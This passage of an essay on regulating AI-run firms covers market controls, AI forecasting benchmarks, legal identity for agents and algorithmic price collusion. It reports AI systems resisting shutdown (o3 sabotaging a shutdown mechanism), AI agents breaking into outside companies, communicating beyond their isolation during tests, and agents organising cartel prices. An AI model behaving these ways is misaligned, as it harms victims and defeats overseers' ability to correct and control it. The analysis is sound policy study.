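Circuit breakers can also do damage. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges automatically halted trading in individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times, which made some of the funds harder to price. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and abandoned it within a week, after it had closed the market early on two of its first four trading days. Many observers thought investors were rushing to sell before the next halt.

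Batch auctions are another way to slow the market down. An exchange normally handles orders one at a time, so a trader who is a thousandth of a second faster than everyone else can take the best deals. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed in 2015 that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at one price. Being slightly faster would gain a trader very little. The economists found that one common opportunity for profit, a brief price gap between two nearly identical investments, typically lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and only 7 thousandths in 2011, as traders competed to be first.

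Versions of both controls could let regulators supervise AI-run firms without matching their speed. A payment system could automatically pause a firm's transfers if they suddenly rose to ten times their normal level. It could also delay every large transfer by a day, giving the regulator's software and staff time to object. Honest firms would lose time, as traders do during a halt.

Automatic controls work best against sudden, large movements through institutions that the state already supervises, and much less well against a slow fraud. They require something to measure and a place to act. A stock exchange provides both, because its prices are public and all its trades pass through its computers. A fraud may produce no such number to measure. A firm could also keep each transfer just below the threshold that triggers a control, or use a payment system that has no threshold.

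### AI agents that broke into other companies

In 2026, AI agents broke into outside companies during tests run by the agents' developers. The developers were unusually well placed to notice, since they ran the agents and could keep complete records of what the agents did.

The most thoroughly investigated attack was on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It took place from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press accounts. Reed and colleagues cite the case as an example of conduct that might be criminal if a person had done it.

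The scale became clear later still, on 26 August, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents had taken part in the test. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Reviewing the messages and files at one minute each would take one person about 29 working weeks, so investigators of such cases will need AI as well. In September, about eight weeks after the attack, the American senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Axios reported.

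According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests that the company had set up incorrectly. The earliest tests took place in April, three to four months before the disclosure.

An AI-run firm could be harder to catch than these agents. OpenAI and Anthropic published what they found, while a rogue firm would have a strong reason to delete its records. But deleting them would not have hidden the attack from Hugging Face, which had its own evidence. A regulator could therefore require victims to report attacks promptly and AI developers to keep their agents' records. In July, Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI had the records of which agents did it. An authority with access to both companies' evidence might have connected the attack to those agents before 20 July.

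## Whether AI forecasts would warn governments in time

A forecast could come before a violation begins, while even the fastest detection comes after. Shulman's case for government control depends on AI advisers foreseeing serious harm. Participants in the 2021 thread debated this premise using a story about war.

### An honest adviser that bargains badly

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes a story about a war between two countries set off by a false alarm, which Critch calls the Flash War. He accepts that better sensors would make such a war less likely, but he also blames the policy of answering threats with threats. He notes that a slower war gives people more chances to make peace.

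A commenter changed the story so that it needed neither a deceptive AI system nor a reckless leader. Leaders hand most military decisions to AI systems that they wrongly believe to be extremely competent. The systems try to serve their leaders but are bad at bargaining. They commit themselves to instant retaliation, which they sincerely believe is the best strategy, and they tell the leaders and persuade them to agree. When something triggers the commitments, either the war moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or the leaders decide that the AI systems are still their best hope.

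Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much control to such incompetent systems. He expected that an AI system powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction would be at least decent at forecasting the danger. Bargaining could still fail and destroy both sides, but the AI should have given its leaders realistic odds of that beforehand.

The commenter was less sure. Leaders might see the systems do well in many other fields and wrongly assume they were good at this one too. Fear of falling behind a rival could also make leaders skip the tests that would have shown the weakness. Governments have also trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before.

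Shulman assumes that skill at forecasting comes with other skills, while the commenter assumes that AI systems could have those other skills but forecast badly, without anyone noticing in time. An honesty test would not show which assumption is right, because the AI systems in the commenter's story believe what they tell their leaders. Even realistic odds might not prevent the war, since leaders might accept a small risk every year until it added up to a large one.

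Governments have so far avoided this much delegation. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites an American law calling for human involvement in nuclear decisions and a late 2024 agreement between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden that AI should never have the authority to launch. It also points out that an AI system would have no data on fighting nuclear wars to learn from, which supports the commenter's worry about competence.

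A human in the loop helps only if that person has some reason to doubt the machine. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz) describes how a Soviet early warning system reported five American missiles on 26 September 1983, at its highest level of confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report the attack to his superiors. He reported a malfunction instead, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles.

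### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters are calibrated if the events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average of

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

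Suppose that 20 of 100 firms will break the law this year, and three forecasters estimate the risk for each firm.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibrated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% for every firm | Yes | 0.16 |
| Ben | 80% for 20 firms, of which 16 offend, and 5% for the other 80, of which 4 offend | Yes | 0.07 |
| Cleo | 100% for the same 20 firms and 0% for the other 80 | No | 0.08 |

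Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are useless for deciding which firms to inspect. Cleo scores almost as well as Ben, yet she told the regulator that four of the offenders posed no risk. So a government needs to know how well its AI forecaster separates dangerous firms from safe ones, and also whether its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen.

### How well AI systems forecast now

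ForecastBench tests how well AI systems estimate the chances of events that have not happened yet, so they cannot have memorised the answers. It compares their estimates with those of superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, found that the best models of the time did worse than superforecasters.

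In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably closed the gap in accuracy with the best human forecasters. The top system, from the startup Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. The institute found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between this system and the superforecasters (p = 0.41), or between the superforecasters and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. This is weaker evidence of parity than a test showing that no difference exists.

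Half of the overall score comes from "dataset questions", which a program generates from data such as share prices and economic statistics. AI systems matched superforecasters on these in May. The other half comes from "market questions", taken from websites where people bet on or forecast real events. Cassi's system ranked above the median superforecaster on these too, the first AI system from a named developer to do so. Market questions are often about one-off events, so they are closer to the questions a government would ask about a particular firm.

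The institute acknowledges a serious weakness in the comparison. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has used statistics to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams, and rarely updated their forecasts. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

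AI systems may also be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for market questions, and the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, checked 527 forecasters and found none that clearly beat the price it was given. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Parity between AI systems and superforecasters on these questions could therefore mean that both add little information to the market price. No market offers a price on whether a particular firm is falsifying its accounts, so a regulator's AI would have to make that forecast without one.

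Newer human forecasts come from Metaculus, a forecasting platform where a team of its professional forecasters competes against a team of the best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the AI team's average score relative to the professionals, where 0 means a tie.

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
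| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead over AI in summer 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system. The choice of AI systems also matters, because a team of all 274 AI entrants scored −12.1.

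AI systems have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won for the first time on 5 September 2026, and others came second and fifth. One question was whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares recent tournament results to exhibition matches, but reports that an AI system can do a week's research in half an hour. A regulator could use that speed to update its forecasts for thousands of firms, which no team of superforecasters could do.

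AI forecasting on short-term questions about public events has developed much as Shulman expected, but the dispute over the Flash War is about a different kind of question.

### What the tests leave out

Catastrophes are rare, and forecasts of rare events are hard to test. Suppose two forecasters assess 100 independent events, each with a 1% chance of happening. One correctly says 1% for each, and the other says 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the second forecaster will have the better Brier score despite understating the danger tenfold. Even when the scores favour the right forecaster, the difference will usually be tiny. A government could easily pick an adviser with an excellent record that badly underestimates the risks the government cares about most.

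Most tests also cover short periods. ForecastBench's preliminary rankings typically appear about ten days after a system enters, once enough dataset questions have been resolved. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were as good at telling which events would happen as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. AI forecasters are too new to have a long record of forecasting several years ahead, though they will still answer such questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one that took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance of halving American respiratory infections by 2040, a forecast that nobody can check for more than a decade.

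Some questions used to test AI forecasters have little to do with government decisions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, criticises benchmarks for including chess players' ratings and podcast rankings. A regulator would more often want to know what will happen if it acts, such as whether a firm will obey an order or move its business elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

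Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead an official. Firms under investigation may go bankrupt more often because regulators tend to investigate firms that are already in trouble, so a forecast of more bankruptcies among investigated firms does not show that investigations cause them. An AI system could try to separate the effect of an investigation from the effect of existing trouble by making a forecast for every combination of relevant facts. Ten yes-or-no facts give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which is impractical for people but takes software fairly little computation. Researchers at the institute are testing this method in a strategy game because they can replay it from the same point with one thing changed.

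Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself. The same article lists several failures, including a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (a set of famous mathematical problems) that year. Some experts think these errors are all one mistake, since different areas of AI tend to advance at the same time. Either way, a regulator of AI-run firms would have the same forecasting problem, because what the firms do next year depends partly on what AI can do by then.

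### Firms that change when the rules change

A regulated firm can change its behaviour once it learns what the regulator is looking for, which can make forecasts of that behaviour wrong. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a general version of this point, now known as the Lucas critique. Economists were using relationships in past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas argued that those relationships depended on what people expected from the old policies, so a new policy could change them.

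His best-known target was the relationship between inflation and unemployment. In past data, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, which suggested that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But once workers and firms came to expect the inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and the benefit largely disappeared.

Financial regulators have the same difficulty. American banks must report cash transactions above 10,000 dollars, so criminals split their money into smaller deposits. A program trained on deposits made before the rule would flag large sums and miss the small ones. More data from before the rule would not help, even if the AI were better.

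Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and know, and work out how they would respond to a new policy. The responses of AI-run firms could be easier to predict in one respect, because a regulator with a copy of a firm's AI system could run it under a proposed rule and see what it does, which is impossible with human managers. The test would be less informative if the system recognised it as a test, or if the owners replaced the system once the rule took effect.

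### When a risk score changes the risk

A forecast can change behaviour even if the rules stay the same. Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave this problem a mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Suppose a regulator publishes the scores of a model with settings *θ*. Firms react, the regulator collects the resulting data, which we can call *D*(*θ*), and it then chooses new settings that would have fitted those data best:

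*θ*(next) = the settings with the lowest average error on *D*(*θ*).

If the regulator repeats this, the settings may approach a stable point, where the model that fits the data best is the one already in use. Three quantities determine whether they are certain to:

- The sensitivity, *ε*, limits how much the data can change when the settings change by one unit.
- The strong convexity, *γ*, measures how sharply the error rises as the settings move away from the best ones.
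- The smoothness, *β*, limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the error, which tells the model which way to adjust.

Under these assumptions, retraining always settles if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

Retraining is guaranteed to settle only if the firms' reaction is weak compared with how firmly the data determine the best settings. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) found that *γ*/*β* is a sharp threshold for gradient descent, a common training method, so the guarantee fails once the reaction exceeds that threshold. If *γ* is zero, retraining can fail to settle even when the reaction is extremely weak.

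A simple example needs only one number. A regulator publishes a forecast, *θ*, of how many firms in every 100 will break a rule. If it forecast zero, 60 would break it. For each additional violation in the forecast, *ε* fewer firms break the rule, because they expect more inspections. The actual number is therefore

60 − *εθ*.

The regulator then uses this year's actual number as next year's forecast. If it measures error by squaring the difference between forecast and result, *γ* and *β* are equal, so repeated retraining settles on a stable forecast if *ε* is below 1.

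| Year | Forecast if *ε* = 0.5 | Actual violations | Forecast if *ε* = 1 | Actual violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 45 | 0 | 60 |
| 3 | 45 | 37.5 | 60 | 0 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 41.25 | 0 | 60 |

With the weaker reaction, the forecast approaches 40, where it is right, but with the stronger one, the regulator is as wrong as possible every year. The regulator could avoid this by working out how firms will react instead of copying last year's figure. It would then forecast 30, which would come true at once because 60 − 30 = 30. A capable AI adviser might manage this, but it would have to estimate the reaction correctly, and AI-run firms could change how they react faster than the adviser could learn.

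A false forecast can also do more good than an accurate one. With the weaker reaction, a forecast of 60 every year would hold violations at 30 instead of 40, but it would be false every year. An honest assistant could not publish it, and firms would eventually stop believing it. The regulator would do better to increase inspections, which would reduce violations without deception.

Cut-offs make the problem worse, because a tiny change in a score can have a large effect. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that decision-makers often act only when a prediction crosses a cut-off, and gives a case in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A regulator could fall into this pattern by inspecting only firms with high scores. These firms behave well while inspectors are watching, so their scores drop below the cut-off. The inspections stop, the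 violations resume and the scores rise again. Inspecting some low-scoring firms at random would reduce the incentive to relapse and show the regulator violations it would otherwise miss.

Some forecasts cause the outcomes they predict. In a story by Critch and Russell, employers use a free prediction tool to avoid hiring people it rates as likely to be arrested. Some of those people cannot find work and turn to theft, and the police use the same tool to decide whom to investigate. The resulting arrests make the predictions look accurate. A regulator's public risk score could similarly ruin an honest company if banks closed its accounts in response. The regulator might then count the collapse as a correct prediction.

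Regulators could keep their scores secret, but officials often have to tell a firm why they are acting against it, and firms can learn a lot from which firms get inspected. Firms can also buy forecasts of what regulators will do. According to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* in The Straits Times, the British startup Mantic gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its sector.

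### From warning to action

Officials also have to act on a good forecast. In October 1985, Colombian geologists published a map showing that an eruption of the volcano Nevado del Ruiz could send mudflows into the town of Armero. Officials did not evacuate the town. On 13 November an eruption sent mudflows into Armero, as the map had shown it could, and about 23,000 people died. The volcanologist Barry Voight later concluded that the authorities had been unwilling to accept the consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm.

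Another ignored warning was about mortgage fraud by firms and borrowers. In September 2004 Chris Swecker, who led criminal investigations at the FBI, publicly warned that it could become an epidemic. The bureau had moved many agents to counterterrorism after the attacks of September 2001, and Swecker later told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that his requests for more resources had failed. Lenders were profiting from the housing boom and voters' homes were rising in value, so few people with influence wanted to end the boom. Governments could find it just as hard to act against AI-run firms that cut prices and enrich shareholders.

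People remember ignored warnings better than successful ones, so these cases don't show how often warnings fail. Before Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in June 1991, scientists set up a five-level alert system and officials evacuated tens of thousands of people. The United States Geological Survey estimates that these measures saved at least 5,000 lives.

A simple rule shows why officials may ignore even a forecast they believe. If acting costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L* that would otherwise happen with probability *p*, a government should act when

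*p* × *L* > *C*.

If suspending a firm for a month would cost $10 million and prevent a possible loss of $200 million, the government should suspend the firm when the chance of that loss is above 5%. But at 10%, nine out of ten such suspensions would prove unnecessary, and the official who ordered them might lose their job. An official who would be blamed equally for a needless suspension and a missed disaster would have reason to suspend the firm only when the chance is above 50%. A more accurate forecast would not change that threshold, but the public record that Shulman hopes for might protect the official if it showed that the adviser was well calibrated.

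Governments have started to buy AI forecasts. The Straits Times reports that Mantic has worked for the British government, but a contract is not evidence that a forecast changed a decision. Veniamin Veselovsky, co-founder of the forecasting startup Preseen, says that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy because they can move fast when they see a chance to make money. Officials may also struggle to tell a sound warning from a merely frightening one, as they do in Christiano's story.

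Governments could shorten the delay by deciding in advance what they will do at each level of risk, as the scientists and officials at Pinatubo did. A forecast above 5% might lead to an inspection, and one above 20% to a temporary limit on the firm's payments. Unlike a volcano, though, a firm that knows these thresholds has a reason to keep its forecast just below them.

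## Whether the law can hold an AI-run firm to account

A regulator that has detected a violation, or correctly forecast one, still has to make the firm stop, pay or change. To do that, it must know who acted, show that the conduct broke a rule, and be able to take away something the firm or its owners value. AI-run firms can make each of these harder.

### Which AI did it?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case set in 2030, in which a householder's AI assistant offers to speed up the home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which consult another company's model, hand small jobs to cheap open-source agents and exchange data with an outside network service. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. According to the records, one version of the assistant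 approved the route, but nobody admits to running it, and the open-source agents no longer exist.

Investigators in such a case could be trying to establish two kinds of identity. Thin identity links an AI system's actions to the person or company behind it, much as banks must identify their customers. Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units, each with a consistent set of goals, so that a penalty can fall on the system that caused the harm.

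Arbel and colleagues think thin identity isn't enough, because owners often can't foresee and prevent what their agents do, and an owner may also be dead, abroad or out of money. They compare the agent to a shop employee who commits a murder. A court might hold the employer liable for careless hiring, but a legal system that could never punish the employee would protect people badly.

Their example of twins shows why thick identity is difficult. Whenever Anna or Betty misbehaves, everyone blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins want exactly the same things, Anna will willingly take the blame while Betty carries on, so a court would have to punish both. With copies of an AI system, whom to punish also depends on what the copies are trying to achieve, which outsiders can't easily observe.

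In 2025 Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3, now an old model, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that no other copy existed and that they would never run again. This suggests that a threat to switch off one copy may have little effect on a system that expects its other copies to continue.

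### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues want to avoid having to count AI systems, so they propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are.

An AI manager would hold a secret digital key, and only acts signed with this key, or with a permission derived from it, would count as the company's. For example, the manager could permit one agent to read network settings and another to spend up to 100 dollars. A public registry would let a bank or supplier check these permissions within a fraction of a second. Investigators could trace any signed act to the permission behind it, and from there to the company and its owners.

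The registry provides thin identity, and thick identity is supposed to develop by itself because the company is liable for everything its agents sign. A manager that gives broad powers to an agent with different goals could lose the company's money, including what it needs to pay for computing power. The manager therefore has a reason to trust only agents that share its goals, and companies that choose badly go out of business.

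The last step is the weakest, because a badly run company could do a lot of damage before it closes and has little reason to be careful when closure is near. The argument also assumes that AI managers guard money competently. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an AI-run vending machine at the Wall Street Journal that lost more than 1,000 dollars, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Later models may do better, but an agent that doesn't protect its money from customers is unlikely to take care to avoid fines.

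Arbel and colleagues do not expect people to adopt A-corps widely by choice. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car can't check its credentials beforehand. Money launderers prefer dealing with someone they can't identify, and many ordinary businesses would rather not ask who they are dealing with. So the law would eventually require agents to present A-corp credentials in significant transactions and require businesses to check them. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm.

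### Registering agents

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes a simpler starting point, which is registration. A company has to register a name and an address where anyone suing it can deliver the papers. AI agents face no equivalent requirement, although developers want them to work for days without supervision. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which an agent has to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling goods online. The agent might sign supply contracts, arrange insurance, set prices and hire people, and a supplier it cheated might not know whom to sue.

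Under Hadfield's proposal, each agent would have a public and lasting registration. Legislators could tie that registration to the user or the developer, who would then answer for everything the agent did. They could also let agents own property and be sued in their own names, but the agents would then need assets or insurance to pay claims. Alan Chan and colleagues had proposed identifiers for AI systems in 2024. Arbel and colleagues consider these identifiers a possible solution only for thin identity.

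Hadfield would also make businesses check an agent's registration before dealing with it, as employers check that a new worker is allowed to work. A regulator could then cut an agent off from lawful business by cancelling its registration. This resembles an off-switch, but it depends on nearly everyone checking. Suppose 95% of suppliers check, and an agent whose registration has been cancelled approaches 50 of them at random. The chance that at least one does not check is

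1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

Cancelling a registration would work much better when the agent needs something that only a few suppliers sell. If it had to buy from one of three large computing companies, and each checked registrations 95% of the time, its chance of finding one that failed to check would be about 14%.

### Companies without owners

Registration leads to a responsible person only if there is one. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law already allows software to run a company that nobody owns. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern 2014) bases this argument on the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible kind of company whose owners are called members. The members' agreement determines how the LLC is run, and it can require the company to do whatever a certain program decides.

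A later version of the idea has three steps:

1. A person sets up two LLCs, and the agreement for each puts the same kind of software in control.
2. The person makes each company a member of the other.
3. The person withdraws from both.

Each company still has a member, as the law may require, but no human owns or controls either company. The software legally owns nothing, but it decides what the companies buy, sign and sue over. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, calls this basic legal personhood or "a very close surrogate of it".

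Bayern considers such companies a useful legal structure, but LoPucki, another law professor, considers them a threat to humanity (*Algorithmic Entities*, 2018). He doubts that American statutes allow an LLC to have no members, but accepts that the method with two companies could work. He expects these companies to do best at crime, because a program has no body to imprison and no fear of capture. The companies could hire people for physical tasks and use their legal identity to hide that no human was in charge.

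Bayern suggests that legislators could amend the law if they disliked the result. LoPucki replies that governments earn money by registering companies, so a state that tightened its rules would lose customers to states and havens that did not. He lists four necessary changes: direct regulation of advanced AI, a ban on companies controlled by software, disclosure of every company's real owners, and systems for tracing money across borders in real time.

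Experiments that LoPucki cites show how hard disclosure was to enforce. Researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half of these firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity document at all. In an earlier test, one of the researchers, J.C. Sharman, set up a Nevada company whose papers did not mention him. He then used a scan of a driving licence with an old address to open an account for the company at one of the five largest American banks.

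It can still be hard to tell whether a program or a person controls an American company. In 2018 LoPucki cited an estimate that a bill requiring American companies to disclose their owners had a 1% chance of passing. Congress passed a similar law less than three years later, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies created in the United States, so the requirement now applies only to certain foreign companies.

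LoPucki would ban software from controlling companies, while Arbel and colleagues would allow it under supervision. Even so, both would make an ownerless LLC illegal, and both need a government that can find out who is behind a company. The A-corp has the advantage of offering honest owners who register a legal way to let AI handle their property without risking all their own money.

### Cartel prices without a cartel

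Even if the authorities know exactly who acted, they can hold a firm to account only if the conduct broke a rule. Many rules depend on what people intended, knew or agreed, and these tests are hard to apply to software. Price fixing is the best-studied example. American and European law forbid competitors to agree on prices, but generally allow each firm to watch the others' prices and choose a high one for itself, even if customers end up paying as much as they would to a cartel. This gap in the law did limited harm while managers found it difficult to keep prices high without talking to one another.

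Colluding without an agreement might be easier for software than for people. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues published an experiment with Q-learning, a simple method by which a program learns from trial and error which actions are most profitable. Two programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. Each could see past prices, but they could not send messages and had no instructions to cooperate. They typically earned 70–90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. If each firm would have made a profit of 100 under competition and 200 in a cartel, each program earned between 170 and 190.

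The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other responded by cutting its own, and both gradually returned to the high price. The programs had learned to punish price cuts, as human cartels do to enforce their agreements. In the main version of the experiment, the profit measure averaged 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

In one typical setting, the programs took about 850,000 rounds to learn this. That is more than 2,000 years if prices change daily, or about 19 months if they change every minute. Firms could train programs in a simulation first, but their rivals might not behave as the simulation assumed.

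Real markets offered some support. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station adjusted its prices. In the 2020 version of the study, stations that adopted the software raised their profit margins by 9% on average, but only if they had competitors nearby. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted the software but did not rise if only one did. The increase began about a year after adoption, which is consistent with programs learning to avoid competition. The researchers could not confirm this because they could not see the software.

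Language models can arrive at prices above the competitive level much faster. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer let two copies of GPT-4, since superseded, set prices in a market like Calvano's for 300 rounds. Prices settled above the competitive level, although the instructions didn't mention collusion. Small changes in wording affected prices, which were higher when the instructions stressed protecting long-run profit than when they mentioned that lower prices attract customers. The agents' written plans included concerns about starting a price war.

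An owner could therefore cause cartel prices without intending to, just by telling an agent to protect profits. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported on a simulation in which AI agents ran competing vending machines, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to its competitors and organised a common price. Existing law covers such an agreement, and the messages would be good evidence. Agents that reach the same price without writing to each other leave no such evidence and may not have broken any law.

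### RealPage and the laws that followed

The leading American case concerns software that competitors share. RealPage, a Texas company, makes software that recommends rents to landlords. According to the Department of Justice, the software relied partly on private data from competing landlords. ProPublica described the practice in October 2022. The department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added several large landlords as defendants.

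In November 2025 the department and RealPage proposed a settlement. RealPage's software would no longer use competitors' private data when calculating rents, and the company could train its models only on private data at least 12 months old. RealPage would also have to change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor. It admitted no wrongdoing and paid the department no fine.

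The proposed settlement came 37 months after ProPublica's report, and the practice had begun well before the report. In a separate private lawsuit, landlords agreed to pay more than $141 million. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers had estimated that pricing software cost renters $3.8 billion in 2023. RealPage denies that its software raises rents unfairly. If the estimate is roughly right, the landlords agreed to pay less than 4% of the cost to renters in that year alone.

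States have since written rules for software. In October 2025 New York banned landlords from setting rents with programs that collect data from several landlords and recommend prices. RealPage challenged the law a month later, arguing that its recommendations are protected speech. California's law covers other industries too. It forbids using a shared pricing program as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or pressuring others to adopt the program's prices, and it makes lawsuits over these practices easier to start. New York's law took effect in December 2025 and California's in January 2026, so courts have had little time to settle what the laws cover.

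These laws deal mainly with firms that share a program or private data, and Calvano's programs shared neither. Even sharing a program is not always illegal. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that Las Vegas hotels had not broken federal competition law merely by licensing the same pricing program. If AI-run firms raise prices by separately watching one another, prosecutors will often lack a rule to apply.

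In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed banning pricing programs that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for cutting prices. To enforce the ban, a regulator could simulate a rival's price cut on a copy of a firm's program and see how the program responds. But a firm in a competitive market also cuts its price when a rival does, so the test would have to distinguish ordinary competition from a temporary price cut meant to punish a rival. A firm could also retrain its program after passing the test.

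### When a firm has too little to lose

Becker's condition for deterrence, *p* × *F* > *G*, assumes that the firm can pay the fine. If *A* is the most that the firm can lose, a fine of *F* with probability *p* deters it from a violation worth *G* only if

*p* × min(*F*, *A*) > *G*,

where min(*F*, *A*) is the smaller of the two amounts. If the gain is 10 million dollars and the firm can lose only 5 million, no probability of detection will deter it. Even a certain penalty leaves the violation profitable, and a larger fine changes nothing. The table shows the probability needed with a fine of 50 million.

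| Most the firm can lose | Probability of a penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 5 million | No probability is high enough |
| 15 million | Above 67% |
| 25 million | Above 40% |
| 50 million or more | Above 20% |

How much the government can take from a firm depends largely on where the gain goes. If a firm with 5 million of its own still holds the 10 million it gained, the government can take 15 million, but only 5 million is left if the firm has already paid the gain out to its owners. Courts can sometimes reverse such payments, but they first have to find whoever received them, and the money is more likely to be gone if enforcement is slow.

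Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after Steven Shavell's 1986 analysis. It applies to human-run firms too, but automation could make it more common. A business with no staff or offices may need little money of its own, and an owner with 50 million could split it among ten AI-run firms, with only 5 million at risk in each.

### Making sure there is something to take

A government can require a firm to post a bond, which is money deposited in advance. In the first section's example, a violation had a 17% chance of leading to a paid fine. Because the government already holds the money, a bond raises that chance to 28%. The bond would have to exceed 10/0.28, or about 36 million, to outweigh a gain of 10 million. A fraudster with 5 million could not post that much, but neither could most honest firms of that size. Bonds are therefore most practical where the possible gain is small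 or the chance of being caught is high.

Compulsory insurance requires less money up front. An insurer can pay victims, and it has a reason to inspect the firm and charge more for dangerous conduct. But insurers usually refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, which includes much of what a rogue firm would do. They also depend on claims being largely independent. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of causing 10 million dollars of damage. An insurer would expect about ten claims a year, or 100 million dollars. If the firms all use the same AI model and fail only when it fails everywhere at once, the average is the same, but the insurer owes nothing in most years and 10 billion dollars about once a century. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims.

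Legislators could also make owners pay what the company can't. An owner with 45 million of other wealth raises the amount at stake in the example from 5 million to 50 million, enough to deter the firm if the chance of a penalty exceeds 20%. Courts already do this in some cases, for instance when an owner has mixed personal and company money or has left the company with far too little. Arbel and colleagues would nevertheless keep limited liability as the default for A-corps. They argue that it encourages people to register, and that punishing owners for harm they could not have prevented deters nobody. However, owners choose how much money to put into a company, so a minimum capital requirement would stop them from using limited liability to take large risks with other people's safety. Owner liability doesn't work if the authorities can't find the owner or if the company has no owner.

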